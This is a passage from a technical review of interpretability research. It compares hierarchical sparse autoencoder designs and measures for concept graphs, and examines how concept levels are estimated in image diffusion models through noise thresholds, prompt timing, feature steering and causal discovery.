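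### Other designs

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, in which "corgi" is the sum of a vector for "dog" and a perpendicular vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Its design, H-SAE, has a top-level dictionary of general features, each with a small dictionary of child features. H-SAE runs a small dictionary only when its general feature is active, and keeps one child each time. Most of the small dictionaries are idle on any given input, so they add little computation. The researchers trained H-SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in several languages. One general feature was active on words about marriage, including the Hindi "shaadi", and had children for divorce and engagement. H-SAE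 reconstructed the activations more accurately than a plain TopK dictionary.

The matching-pursuit dictionary in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) picks its features one at a time and has no parents or levels. If the dictionary contains $f_1$ for "dog" and $f_2$ for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, a picture of a corgi activates both in turn. But if it contains the combined direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, that feature alone can represent the corgi, so "dog" does not activate. The design therefore allows a hierarchy but does little to prevent absorption. According to Cao and colleagues, it recovered a known hierarchy from artificial data that the nested design could not fully reconstruct. In their own tests on GPT-2 Small, it had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than a plain dictionary.

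Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, object to trees altogether. A tree cannot put "guide dog" under both "dog" and "working animal". Their adaptive graph SAE lets each feature have up to three parents and judges the parents as a set. For a child *c* and a set of parents *P*, they compute

$$S(c, P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p \big\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c d_c \rVert^2}$$

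over the inputs that activate the child. The whole set must be active on enough of those inputs, and its score must beat that of every smaller subset and every rival set of the same size. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. The resulting graph then guides further training of the dictionary, and the program draws the graph again from the revised features until both settle down.

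On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, this gave a graph in which 7,091 of 30,720 features had parents, and 23.55 per cent of those had more than one. For example, a feature for the word "appellant" in lawsuits had parents for appeal courts, for words such as "appeal", and for the parties to a case. The child was active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active, but on at most 38 per cent of any individual parent's active tokens.

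However, the score can be negative even for a clean hierarchy. Suppose "dog" points along $f_1$ and "corgi" along $f_2$, and both have the value 1 on a corgi. The score is −1 because the child contains nothing of the parent. In the family of solutions from the discussion of absorption, where $\delta$ is the share of the parent that the child has taken over, the score for this pair is positive only when $\delta$ is between one third and one. The rule therefore finds edges where children partly duplicate their parents, and it could miss them where the dictionary has separated the two cleanly. Shen and colleagues' design recovered every parent set in a test on 24 artificial features, but they had generated the directions so that related features were correlated.

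### Seven requirements

Each of these groups chose its own tests. Grandien and colleagues drew up seven requirements for a hierarchy of concepts and a measure for each, none of which needs a human-made taxonomy:

| Requirement | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each node is a concept people can understand | Monosemanticity: how similar the feature's pictures are to each other |
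| Abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent | Share of edges where the child has the higher monosemanticity |
| Sibling similarity | Children of one parent have something in common | Average similarity between the siblings' strongest pictures |
| Activation implication | An active child comes with an active parent | Share of the child's inputs that activate the parent |
| Activation dominance | The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of their shared inputs where this holds |
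| Frequent refinement | A parent usually comes with one of its children | Share of the parent's inputs that activate a child |
| Conditional correlation | Parent and children grow stronger together | Rank correlation of their strengths |

A feature's monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pictures, weighted toward pictures that activate the feature strongly. A feature for golden retrievers should score higher than one for animals, so the score is also a proxy for how specific a feature is.

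In formulas, let $a_p$ and $a_c$ be the strengths of a parent and a child on one input, with $A = 1$ for an active feature and $A = 0$ otherwise. Then

$$\text{implication} = P(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1)$$

$$\text{dominance} = P(a_p \ge a_c \mid A_p = 1,\ A_c = 1)$$

$$\text{correlation} = \rho_s\Big(a_p,\ \max_{c \in C(p)} a_c\Big)$$

In the last line, $C(p)$ is the set of the parent's children, and $\rho_s$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values. The correlation covers only inputs where at least one child is active.

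The co-activation recipe uses implication to draw edges, so a high implication score is expected. Dominance and correlation are more informative because they depend on activation strengths, which the recipe does not require to rise or fall together.

### Soft absorption

Besides ordinary absorption, Grandien and colleagues found a gradual version, which they call soft absorption. The parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

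The earlier model of absorption shows how this can happen. Let the activation for a corgi be $f_1 + s f_2$, where *s* is how strongly the picture shows the features of a corgi. As before, "dog" has the encoder $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the decoder $f_1$, while "corgi" has the encoder $f_2$ and the decoder $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The values are then $z_{\text{dog}} = 1 - \delta s$ and $z_{\text{corgi}} = s$. With $\delta = 0.2$:

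| Strength *s* | "corgi" | "dog" | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | $f_1 + 0.5 f_2$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | $f_1 + f_2$ |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | $f_1 + 2 f_2$ |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | $f_1 + 4 f_2$ |

The reconstruction is exact in every row. Implication is 1 because "dog" is always active, but dominance is 0.25 because "dog" is the stronger feature in one of the four rows. The correlation is −1, and the clearest corgi has the weakest "dog" value. At a strength of 5, "dog" would reach zero, and the soft absorption would become ordinary absorption.

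On CLIP, every dictionary type that produced a graph had a positive average correlation, but each also had a substantial number of parents with a negative correlation. A graph drawn from counts does not show these negative correlations, which would matter to someone who read the value of "dog" as a measure of how clearly a picture shows a dog.

A low score on a single input is not necessarily a fault. Grandien and colleagues give the example of a picture of an egg, for which the model may have higher confidence in "egg" than in anything related to chickens. Dominance also depends on scale, since doubling a feature's values and halving the length of its direction vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged but can change which feature counts as stronger.

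### Six dictionaries on the same pictures

Grandien and colleagues applied their measures to six types of dictionary and three models, with three training runs for each combination, using only images as inputs. Two of the models, CLIP and DINOv2, turn an image into a list of numbers and are not generative. DINOv2 was trained on images alone. The third model, Google's Gemma-4 E2B, generates text, but the researchers gave it images without a prompt and took activations only at the image patches. None of the three generates images, so the results may not carry over to diffusion models.

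Four of the six types were a plain TopK dictionary, the nested dictionaries of Bussmann and colleagues, H-SAE and matching pursuit. The fifth divides the features into groups, each with its own sparsity penalty. The sixth nests the number of active features instead of the size of the dictionary. It rebuilds each activation from the 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144, with most weight on the sparsest reconstruction. Allowing more active features probably makes it easier for parents and children to be active together.

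H-SAE comes with a graph of its own. For the others, the researchers used the co-activation recipe. These are the averages for CLIP, where level 1 is the top of the hierarchy:

| Dictionary | Nodes | Edges | Deepest level | Nodes at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.67 | 80 |
| Separate groups | 974 | 2,641 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Nested sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.00 | 2 |
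| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.67 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Most of the graphs are therefore little more than parents with one layer of children. Even without special training, the plain dictionary placed a third of its features in a graph and scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. But its parents were often active when none of their children were, and the activation strengths of parents and children did not match well.

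The dictionary with nested sizes did worse than its low absorption in Gemma 2 2B would suggest. Its graph had half as many nodes as the plain dictionary's, and its abstractness was close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Grandien and colleagues conclude that this training reduces absorption but mostly leaves abstract features in the graph. The two studies used very different settings. This dictionary had 6,144 features instead of 65,536 and learned from whole pictures instead of words.

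Nested sparsity gave the largest and deepest of the graphs built from counts, but duplicate features may account for some of its size. For about 1,700 features, or about half of the nodes, more than half of the pictures that activate either the feature or a sibling activate both. Specificity increased most clearly between the first and second levels, and deeper levels differed little. A chain of near-duplicates could look like a deep hierarchy if each feature is active on slightly fewer pictures than the one above it.

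H-SAE had near-perfect activation patterns but scored near zero on abstractness. The activation patterns result from the gate, which prevents a child from being active without its parent and ensures that an active parent always has an active child, whatever the features mean. The abstractness score is worse than chance and means that nearly every child scored as less specific than its parent. A child can score this way without being a useful general concept, because pictures that have little in common give a low monosemanticity, which counts as abstractness in this measure. For example, one parent stood for kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to rooms, and for one of them even the pictures that activated it most strongly had nothing obvious in common.

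The structure of H-SAE may contribute to this. Each of the 361 general features had exactly 16 children, whether or not its concept divides into 16 kinds. Since 32 general features were active on each picture, the average general feature was active on about 9 per cent of all pictures, and its 16 children had to cover all of those. Many of these pictures may have had little to do with the parent's concept, just as political words weakly activated the time feature. But Muchane and colleagues found readable children in activations from text, so the failure may be specific to this setting.

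Whether the graph for matching pursuit is empty depends on how the researchers looked for edges. When they used a different measure, which compares the strengths of two features on the inputs that activate the child, they got a graph of 504 nodes. This graph was not a sensible hierarchy, because only 3 per cent of its edges led to a more specific child, and parents were active on only 12 per cent of their children's inputs.

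To check some of the measures, Grandien and colleagues applied them to ImageNet's human-made class hierarchy, using up to 1,000 pictures per class. They treated a picture as activating every class it belonged to. The child was more specific than its parent in 94 per cent of the edges, and the average similarity between siblings was 0.86. This supports using monosemanticity to judge which concept is more general. The check does not test dominance or correlation, because class membership is all-or-nothing and gives no strengths to compare. It also does not validate the extracted graphs, which the researchers did not compare with ImageNet's hierarchy.

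### What the dictionary adds and what the encoder adds

Every row of the CLIP table used the same encoder and images, so the differences in graph size, from zero to more than 6,000 nodes, must come from the method. The general pattern also held with other encoders. Nested sparsity produced 1,976 nodes for DINOv2 and 2,905 for Gemma-4, while the plain dictionary produced 833 and 854. Whether CLIP's hierarchy appears to have two levels or five depends mostly on the choice of dictionary.

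The number of nodes varied little between training runs. The plain dictionary's count for CLIP, for example, had a standard deviation of only 42. Grandien and colleagues take this as a sign that the structure is stable, but two graphs can be the same size and contain different concepts. For nested dictionaries, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that training does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels. Matching the nodes and edges across runs would be a better test.

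The encoder also affects the hierarchy. The nested-sparsity dictionary trained on CLIP produced the graph that put swimming pools and billiards under "pool" and split billiards into two kinds. Grandien and colleagues argue that the two were grouped because CLIP's captions use the same word for both. If so, improving the dictionary should not remove the grouping, because CLIP itself places the pictures close together.

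Training the same dictionary design on DINOv2, which learned without captions, could test this explanation. If the shared word is responsible, the dictionary should not group billiards with swimming pools. If it still did, the cause might be visual, since pictures of both often show a flat, brightly coloured rectangle with a raised edge. The published examples all come from CLIP, so this plausible explanation remains untested.

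### Scores for the newest designs

The comparison did not include Tree SAE or the adaptive graph SAE. Cao and colleagues published their work a month before it and used their own test of pairs. Shen and colleagues cite the comparison but score their graphs with three different tests on held-out data. The first checks whether the parents' activity still predicts the child's contribution, and the second checks whether the child adds anything beyond its parents. In the third, a language model reads the features' labels and judges whether the relation makes sense, without being told which method produced it.

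They trained several designs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, including another single-parent design that links features across four dictionaries of increasing size. The table gives the percentage of sampled relations that passed:

| Design | Sensible labels, one parent | Sensible labels, several parents | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive graph SAE | 77 | 75 | 70 |
| Plain, edges added afterwards | 69 | 58 | 41 |
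| Nested sizes, edges added afterwards | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| Linked dictionaries | 57 | – | 51 |
| Tree SAE | 23 | – | 19 |

The first two tests closely resemble the conditions the adaptive graph SAE uses to choose parents, so the label judgements give the fairer comparison. On those, the adaptive graph SAE leads the plain dictionary by 8 points for children with one parent and 17 for children with several. Tree SAE comes last here, although it had the most valid pairs in Cao and colleagues' own test. The two studies used different models and definitions of a good pair, and Tree SAE had only about 41 active features per token here, compared with about 50 for the others.

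Scoring both designs on the seven requirements would help settle this. Tree SAE would get a perfect score on activation implication because of its gate, as H-SAE did. Abstractness, dominance and conditional correlation would be more informative because the gate does not determine them.

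## Finding the level of a concept in an image diffusion model

A diffusion model generates coarse structure first and fine detail later. Its first steps can determine only features such as the positions of the main objects. Several groups have therefore used the noise level at which a model determines a concept to measure how abstract the concept is.

### What remains visible through noise

Suppose a noisy image was made from one of two known pictures, A and B. Under the mixing formula given earlier, the chance of guessing correctly which one it was depends on

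$$d' = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\lVert x_A - x_B \rVert$$

If the pictures differ by *c* in each of *n* pixels and are otherwise identical, the distance on the right is $c\sqrt{n}$. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, the square root in front is about 0.1. With *c* = 1, a highlight in an eye that covers 4 pixels then gives a *d′* of 0.2, and the best possible guess is right only 54 per cent of the time. A dog's body that covers 10,000 pixels gives a *d′* of 10, and the guess is almost never wrong. When $\bar\alpha_t$ has risen to 0.9, the highlight has a *d′* of 6, and the guess is almost never wrong for it either. A real model chooses among far more than two pictures, but large differences still become visible before small ones.

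### When a leopard becomes a wolf

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, measured what a model keeps at each noise level. They added noise to a picture up to some timestep, then had a diffusion model trained on ImageNet turn it back into a clean picture. The model received no category label or prompt, so anything the new picture shared with the original, beyond chance, came from information left in the noisy picture.

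With a little noise, a leopard remained a leopard with slightly different eyes. With more noise, it became a wolf whose eyes, nose and ears resembled the leopard's. With even more, it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

To measure this on 10,000 pictures, they passed the old and new versions of each through an image classifier and compared the activations. The early layers of a classifier respond mostly to local details, and the last layer gives the category. Similarity in the last layer dropped sharply at about half the maximum timestep, while similarity in the early layers declined smoothly. At timesteps beyond the drop, similarity was highest in the early layers.

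This complicates the use of noise as a measure of abstraction. Ho, Jain and Abbeel, who introduced this kind of experiment in 2020, concluded that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. Sclocchi and colleagues disagree, because some small details outlasted the category. They also ran a control on artificial data with two clusters and no parts. The category again changed at a particular noise level, but the classifier's early layers changed along with its last one.

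### Why the class has a critical noise level

To explain the pattern, Sclocchi and colleagues analysed artificial data with a known tree of parts. A class, such as "leopard", produces *s* parts, such as a head and paws. Each part produces *s* smaller parts, and this repeats down to the bottom row, which stands for the pixels. Each level has *v* possible symbols, and each symbol has *m* alternative versions, so leopards can differ. No two symbols share a version, so only a fraction $f = m/v^{s-1}$ of all possible combinations is valid.

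Noise makes the symbols in the bottom row uncertain. Let *p* be the average probability that an ideal observer gives to the correct symbol at one level. The observer then has all *s* parts of a symbol right with probability $q = p^s$. Let $r = (m-1)/(mv-1)$ be the chance that another valid combination, picked at random, stands for the same symbol. At the next level up, the probability of the correct symbol is approximately

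$$p' = \frac{q + rf(1-q)}{q + f(1-q)}$$

With 32 symbols, 8 versions of each and 2 parts per symbol, *f* is 0.25. Applying the formula ten times, from the bottom row to the class, gives:

| | Bottom row | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Level 8 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| More noise | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The two cases start close together, but one ends near certainty and the other at pure chance. The threshold between them is *p* = 0.29, where the formula returns its input unchanged. Above it, the observer can use one part to correct another, because only a quarter of all pairs are valid. Below it, errors accumulate from level to level. Such a threshold exists only if *s* times *f* is below about 1. Otherwise, even slight noise destroys the class in a very deep tree.

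In the second row of the table, the class is at chance, but each symbol in the bottom row of the tree still has a probability of 0.25, eight times chance. The denoised picture can therefore have a new class and still contain many of the old details. (The full calculation also passes information back down the tree, which the table leaves out.) The class has a sharp threshold that can serve as its level, but a single detail fades gradually and has no clear level.

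The calculation assumes a perfect denoiser, so the threshold is a property of the data. A trained model should show the same threshold if it has learned the data well. The noise level of a concept alone is therefore not evidence of how a particular network organises what it has learned.

### Coarse to fine without a hierarchy

A picture can also emerge from coarse to fine when it has no hierarchy. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero et al., 2024) shows this with Gaussian random fields, which are random patterns that vary strongly at large scales and weakly at fine scales. Noise hides the fine variation first, so denoising restores the patterns from coarse to fine even though they contain no objects or parts.

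To tell the two cases apart, they measured which regions of a picture change together when a model adds noise and removes it again. If $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between the changes in regions *i* and *j*, the typical size of a block that changes together is

$$\chi = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}$$

This value is 1 if every region changes independently, and 5 if the regions change in perfectly correlated blocks of five. In the random fields, the distance over which changes are correlated keeps growing until the noise is complete. In data with a tree of parts, the blocks are largest at the critical noise level, where a change near the top of the tree alters everything below it.

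Real pictures showed the same pattern as the tree. The researchers ran the model 128 times from each of 344 starting pictures, divided every picture into 49 patches and used CLIP to compare the patches. The blocks were largest at 60 to 70 per cent of the maximum timestep. They found a similar peak in a text diffusion model, which hides tokens instead of adding noise. With about 60 per cent of the tokens hidden, the changes were correlated over seven or eight tokens.

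A peak could also occur if the pictures formed many separate clusters, because near the threshold some runs would switch cluster and change everywhere while others would change very little. But this would not explain why the blocks are small and local at lower noise levels. The result is good evidence that pictures and text have layers of structure, though it does not identify the concepts in each layer.

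### Adding a word to the prompt late

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, made an early attempt to place named concepts on such a scale. Their paper is mostly a theory of when one can recover a hierarchy of hidden causes from data. They applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4 but acknowledged that the theory gives no guarantee for diffusion models.

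The model made each picture in 50 steps, starting from pure noise at step 0. To find the level of "dog", Kong and colleagues started with the prompt "a tree with long branches, in a cartoon style" and added "dog" from step 0, 5 or 15 onwards. The dog appeared only when they added the word at step 0. "Wide eyes" also worked when they added it at step 5. They defined a concept's level as the latest step at which adding it still works, so "dog" is above "wide eyes".

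The timing orders the concepts but doesn't show which are linked, so it would allow an arrow from "dog" to "branch" as readily as one from "dog" to "eyes". Kong and colleagues therefore changed a high-level concept and looked for changes in the lower ones. They compared a picture of "a dog with wide eyes and a wilting tree with short branches" with one whose prompt said "a big dog" but was otherwise identical. The eyes changed considerably but the branches did not, so the graph has an arrow from "dog" to "eyes" and none from "dog" to "branch". The other concepts in the graph are "tree", "ears" and "leaf". If the test works as intended, it should put "ears" under "dog", and "branch" and "leaf" under "tree".

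This small graph looks sensible, but the evidence consists of example pictures for six concepts the researchers chose. Making the dog bigger enlarges everything attached to it, so a collar would pass the same test as the eyes. The test also needs a control showing that an equally large change to something else, such as the sky, does not change the eyes.

A concept's level can also differ between pictures. In another example, Kong and colleagues began with "a picture of a person" and successfully added a sketch style at step 10 and wide eyes at step 20. In the dog example, wide eyes could be added no later than step 5. Eyes probably take up more of a picture of a person than of a scene with a dog and a tree, and if so, the level depends partly on their size.

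When they reversed the order and added the sketch style at step 20, it did not appear. They take this as evidence that the style is the higher-level concept. But wide eyes are neither a kind of sketch nor a part of one. The style affects the whole picture and the eyes affect a small region, and this difference is enough to explain the result.

### When the layout appears

Prompt timing shows how late a word can still affect the picture's content, but the model may have determined that content earlier. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the same model. They trained a separate dictionary of 5,120 features for each of three blocks of the network at the first, middle and last steps. Each activation belongs to one square of a grid laid over the picture, so a feature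 has a location as well as a strength.

To name the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used other vision models to outline and label the objects. A feature received an object's label if the area where it was active overlapped enough with the object. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, and used a cut-off of 0.5.

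Tinaz and colleagues then used the named features to predict where each object would be in the finished pictures for 5,000 new prompts. In the middle block of the network, predictions from the first step had an average IoU of about 0.26, which for predicted and actual regions of equal size would mean sharing about 41 per cent of their area. The model's own estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable at that step. The overlap was higher at the middle step and then levelled off, which suggests that the layout was mostly settled by the middle step. Errors in the automatic outlines also limited the later scores.

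The figure of 0.26 is hard to judge without a baseline. Objects are often near the centre of a picture, so a prediction borrowed from another picture would also overlap to some extent. A better test is to move the objects. Tinaz and colleagues strengthened an object's features in one quarter of the picture and weakened them elsewhere, then checked where the object ended up. They did this for ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog. They also tried to change the style of whole pictures by adding features for a cartoon look, for paintings and for sea and sand:

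| Stage | Object in the intended quarter | Picture closer to the intended style | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

An object would land in the intended quarter by chance 25 per cent of the time, so the early result is strong evidence that the features affect the layout. The later decline is harder to interpret because weaker steering may account for some of it. The strength setting was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The style score counts any increase in similarity to the intended style, so even a random change might succeed about half the time. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, and the early edits mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the style.

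This evidence suggests that layout comes before style, although most people would call a style more abstract than the position of a dog. The result also conflicts with the sketch example, in which adding "sketch" to the prompt at step 20 failed. Steering the same model towards a cartoon look during the middle stage, roughly steps 20 to 40, succeeded. A concept's level can therefore depend on whether researchers change the prompt or the activations. The early failure might also be due to the dictionary, because Tinaz and colleagues chose the early style features by matching their labels to those of the middle-stage features, and the best match may not have represented a style.

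Separate dictionaries cause a wider problem for graphs, because a feature from the first step is not automatically matched to one from the last. Features become more specific over the steps. The average similarity between a feature's labels rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.664 at the last, while the similarity between different features fell from 0.433 to 0.344. In one picture of a church, the predicted region covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the last, probably because other features represented those parts by then. An early feature that covers many different objects might represent a general concept or just be imprecise.

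### Links that people would not draw

In each of these experiments, the researchers or their labelling tools supplied the concepts. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, by Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), searched a whole vocabulary for links instead. Their method, Conceptor, describes one concept in Stable Diffusion as a weighted sum of words:

$$w^{*} = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

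Each $w_i$ is the vector for one of about 50,000 tokens in the text encoder's vocabulary, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. To find the weights for "snake", Conceptor starts with 100 pictures the model made from a prompt for a snake. It trains a small network to assign weights so that putting the weighted sum in place of a word in the prompt helps the model remove noise from those pictures. A second term in the loss concentrates the weight on the 50 tokens with the largest weights.

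To explain a single picture, Conceptor removes one word at a time and generates the picture again from the same starting noise. If the new picture is nearly identical to the original, as measured by CLIP, the word stays out. The remaining words can be surprising. For one picture of a snake, they were "twisted" and "gecko", and a camel had the texture and colour of "cashmere". Sweet peppers were linked to "fingers", apparently because of their shape. Pictures for "crane" combined the machine's appearance with the bird's shape.

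None of these is an is-a or part-whole relation, so a graph limited to hierarchies would leave them out. They are also fairly reproducible. Across three sets of training pictures and starting points, 72 to 80 per cent of the ten strongest words stayed the same.

Conceptor finds words that can reproduce the pictures, but the model may not use those words when it processes "snake". Removing "gecko" from the sum shows only that the substitute prompt depends on it, not that the original prompt does. A word's effect also depends on the others in the sum. On its own, "link" produces the video game character Link, but among the words for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides. An edge from "bridge" to "link" would therefore mislead anyone who read it without the other words. Conceptor also fits one set of weights for all noise levels, so it can't put the linked concepts in order.

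### Coarse does not mean general

A noise level measures how soon something becomes visible, which depends on its size and contrast. Suppose a picture shows a dog or a cat, either of which could be black or white. Black and white coats differ by 1 in each of 10,000 pixels, so at the noise level of the first example their *d′* is 10. If the dog and the cat differ by 0.5 in only 400 pixels around the head, their *d′* is 1, and the best guess is right 69 per cent of the time. The colour therefore becomes clear well before the species, and ordering concepts by noise level would put "black" above "dog", although "black" is not a broader category that includes all dogs.

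In an is-a relation, a concept can't be settled before its parent. Every corgi is a dog, so once the image is settled as a corgi, it is also settled as a dog. But both can be settled at the same moment, and then the noise level can't be used to tell which is the parent. An example from Kong and colleagues fits this. When they changed the model's internal representation at the first step, some directions altered an animal's breed and others altered its species. Changes at 60 per cent of the maximum timestep affected a dog's collar, a cat's eyes and the pattern on a shirt. The noise level therefore separated species and breed from small details, but not from each other.

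Part-whole relations suit this scale better, since an eye is never larger than the face that contains it. The theory of Sclocchi and colleagues also concerns parts. Its tree runs from a leopard to its head to its eyes, and has no level for "animal" above "leopard". In their follow-up, they accept that pictures also emerge from coarse to fine at the level of pixels, and describe their own account as a complementary one about meaningful features, such as the eyes, mouth and nose of a face. Even for parts, the order may not hold between different pictures, because an eye in a close-up can be larger than a whole dog in the distance.

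One could test whether noise also orders kinds by generality by repeating the leopard experiment with labels at several levels of WordNet. At each noise level, one would count how often the new picture still shows a leopard, a cat of any kind, and an animal. The broader labels would need a correction for chance, since a random ImageNet picture is much more likely to show an animal than a leopard. If "animal" survived more noise than "leopard" after that correction, the noise level would give some information about generality as well as size.

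## A worked extraction from Stable Diffusion by causal discovery

Ordering concepts by noise level does not show which of them are linked. *Beyond the Black Box*, which Kong, Xie and colleagues posted in December 2025 and later revised, uses causal discovery to add the links. The researchers trained dictionaries on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three noise levels, recorded the strongest features in each of 10,000 samples, and ran a causal discovery algorithm on these records. They also proved a theorem about when a learned hierarchy must match the true one. The theorem and the extraction rely on different assumptions, so the resulting graphs are hard to interpret.

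### Wholes as effects of their parts

Kong, Xie and colleagues model a general concept in a picture as an effect of its parts. In their selection model, eyes, noses and mouths could in principle appear in any combination, and only some combinations result in "face". Most causal models of pictures instead treat the general concept as the cause, so a face causes the eyes and the mouth.

Selection can make unrelated variables dependent. Suppose a university admits students on their total marks in maths and French. Even if the two marks are unrelated among applicants, they will be related among those admitted, because anyone with a low mark in one subject needed a high mark in the other. In the same way, the parts of a real face match because mismatched parts would not have made a face. If "face" instead caused each part separately, the left eye could be blue and the right eye brown, unless the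 model also linked the parts.

One can still use a selection model to generate pictures from the top down, by choosing a whole and then drawing parts from the combinations that produce it. With $D$ for the text prompt, $Z_1$ for the most abstract concepts, $Z_L$ for the most detailed ones and $X$ for the picture, the process is

$$Z_1 \sim P(Z_1 \mid D), \qquad Z_{l+1} \sim P(Z_{l+1} \mid Z_l), \qquad X \sim P(X \mid Z_L)$$

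This order suits a diffusion model, which forms large structures before small ones. The causal arrows point the other way, from parts to wholes, so Kong, Xie and colleagues call the parts "parents".

### What the theorem guarantees

Several sets of hidden variables often fit the same data equally well. Suppose pictures of faces vary only in eye size *e* and mouth width *m*, which are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Then $(e+m)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e-m)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and follow that curve. A model built on these two mixtures can produce exactly the same pictures as one built on eye size and mouth width, so no number of pictures could show which pair is the true one.

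An identifiability theorem gives conditions that rule out such alternatives. Here the result is that every learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept:

$$\hat Z_i = h_i\big(Z_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

The function $h_i$ is invertible, and $\pi$ only renumbers the concepts. A learned "eye" variable might use a different scale from the true one, but it would contain nothing about the mouth.

For pictures, the theorem has four conditions. The concepts at each level, together with some independent noise, must determine the picture, and the picture must determine them. Their probabilities must vary smoothly. Finally, the parts must vary with the whole in enough different ways. A whole with *n* parts needs *n* + 1 settings whose effects on the parts are not combinations of one another. For example, if every change to a face widened the eyes and the mouth together, nobody could separate the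 two.

The last condition is the sparsity condition, which the researchers treat as a form of causal minimality, a preference for the simplest causal explanation. For every part *P*, there must be a set $\mathcal{W}$ of wholes that have *P* in common and nothing else:

$$\bigcap_{W \in \mathcal{W}} \text{parts}(W) = \{P\}$$

Suppose a car has a wheel and a door, and a bicycle has a wheel and a saddle. They share only the wheel, so "wheel" meets the condition. "Saddle" meets it only once the data include another whole with a saddle, such as a horse with a rider. Kong, Xie and colleagues give the example of knights and horses, which a model would learn as one concept if they always appeared together.

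The learned model must also have no more links than the true one, so that $|\text{parts}(\hat W)| \le |\text{parts}(W)|$ for each learned whole $\hat W$ and its true counterpart $W$.

The proof starts at the top of the hierarchy and works down. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities of some top-level concepts, *c*, and leaves the others alone. Suppose a second model produces the same pictures, and let $\hat v$ be the concepts in that model that the change leaves alone. Comparing prompt *u* with a reference prompt $u_0$ gives, for each $\hat v_j$,

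$$\sum_i \frac{\partial}{\partial c_i}\Big[\log p(c \mid u) - \log p(c \mid u_0)\Big]\,\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial \hat v_j} = 0$$

Each new prompt adds an equation. Once there are as many independent equations as concepts in *c*, every $\partial c_i / \partial \hat v_j$ must be zero. The true concepts that changed therefore depend only on the second model's changing concepts. The limit on links ensures that both models have the same number of changing concepts, so the two groups contain the same information.

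This identifies groups of concepts, such as "wheel and door" or "wheel and saddle". Taking the overlap of several groups isolates single concepts, and this step relies on the sparsity condition. The top level then plays the role of the prompt for the level below, and the same argument applies at each level down to the most detailed concepts.

### From the world to the model

Kong, Xie and colleagues describe their method as extracting a model's "innate" concept graph. They use "innate" to refer to the process that generates natural data. For example, eyes and noses are parts of faces in the world before anyone trains a model. On this definition, the graph describes what a picture can contain, which may differ from what Stable Diffusion has learned.

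The theorem assumes that the world and the model have the same kind of sparse hierarchy. If they do, and the model reproduces the distribution of pictures, then its concepts must match the true ones. But Stable Diffusion is a denoising network built without separate variables for faces and eyes, and good pictures alone do not show that it has learned them. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, credit part of the success of generative models to implicit representations of their data, but add that deep networks obscure these representations.

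The sparse autoencoder is supposed to fill this gap, but with *K* = 10 it limits how many features are active at once, whereas the theorem limits how many parts each whole has. "Face" could still be linked to 200 detail features, ten at a time. Kong, Xie and colleagues say only that the autoencoder approximates their condition, and they give no bound on the error. The features also fit poorly with the assumption of smooth probabilities, because each one is exactly zero on most inputs.

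### Three dictionaries and one table

Kong, Xie and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for timesteps 899, 500 and 100 on pictures generated from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written captions. Each dictionary had 5,120 features and *K* = 10, and took about eight hours to train on one GPU. The image generator added fresh randomness between steps. This randomness probably helps causal discovery, because without it the prompt and the noisy picture at timestep 899 would completely determine the features at the later timesteps.

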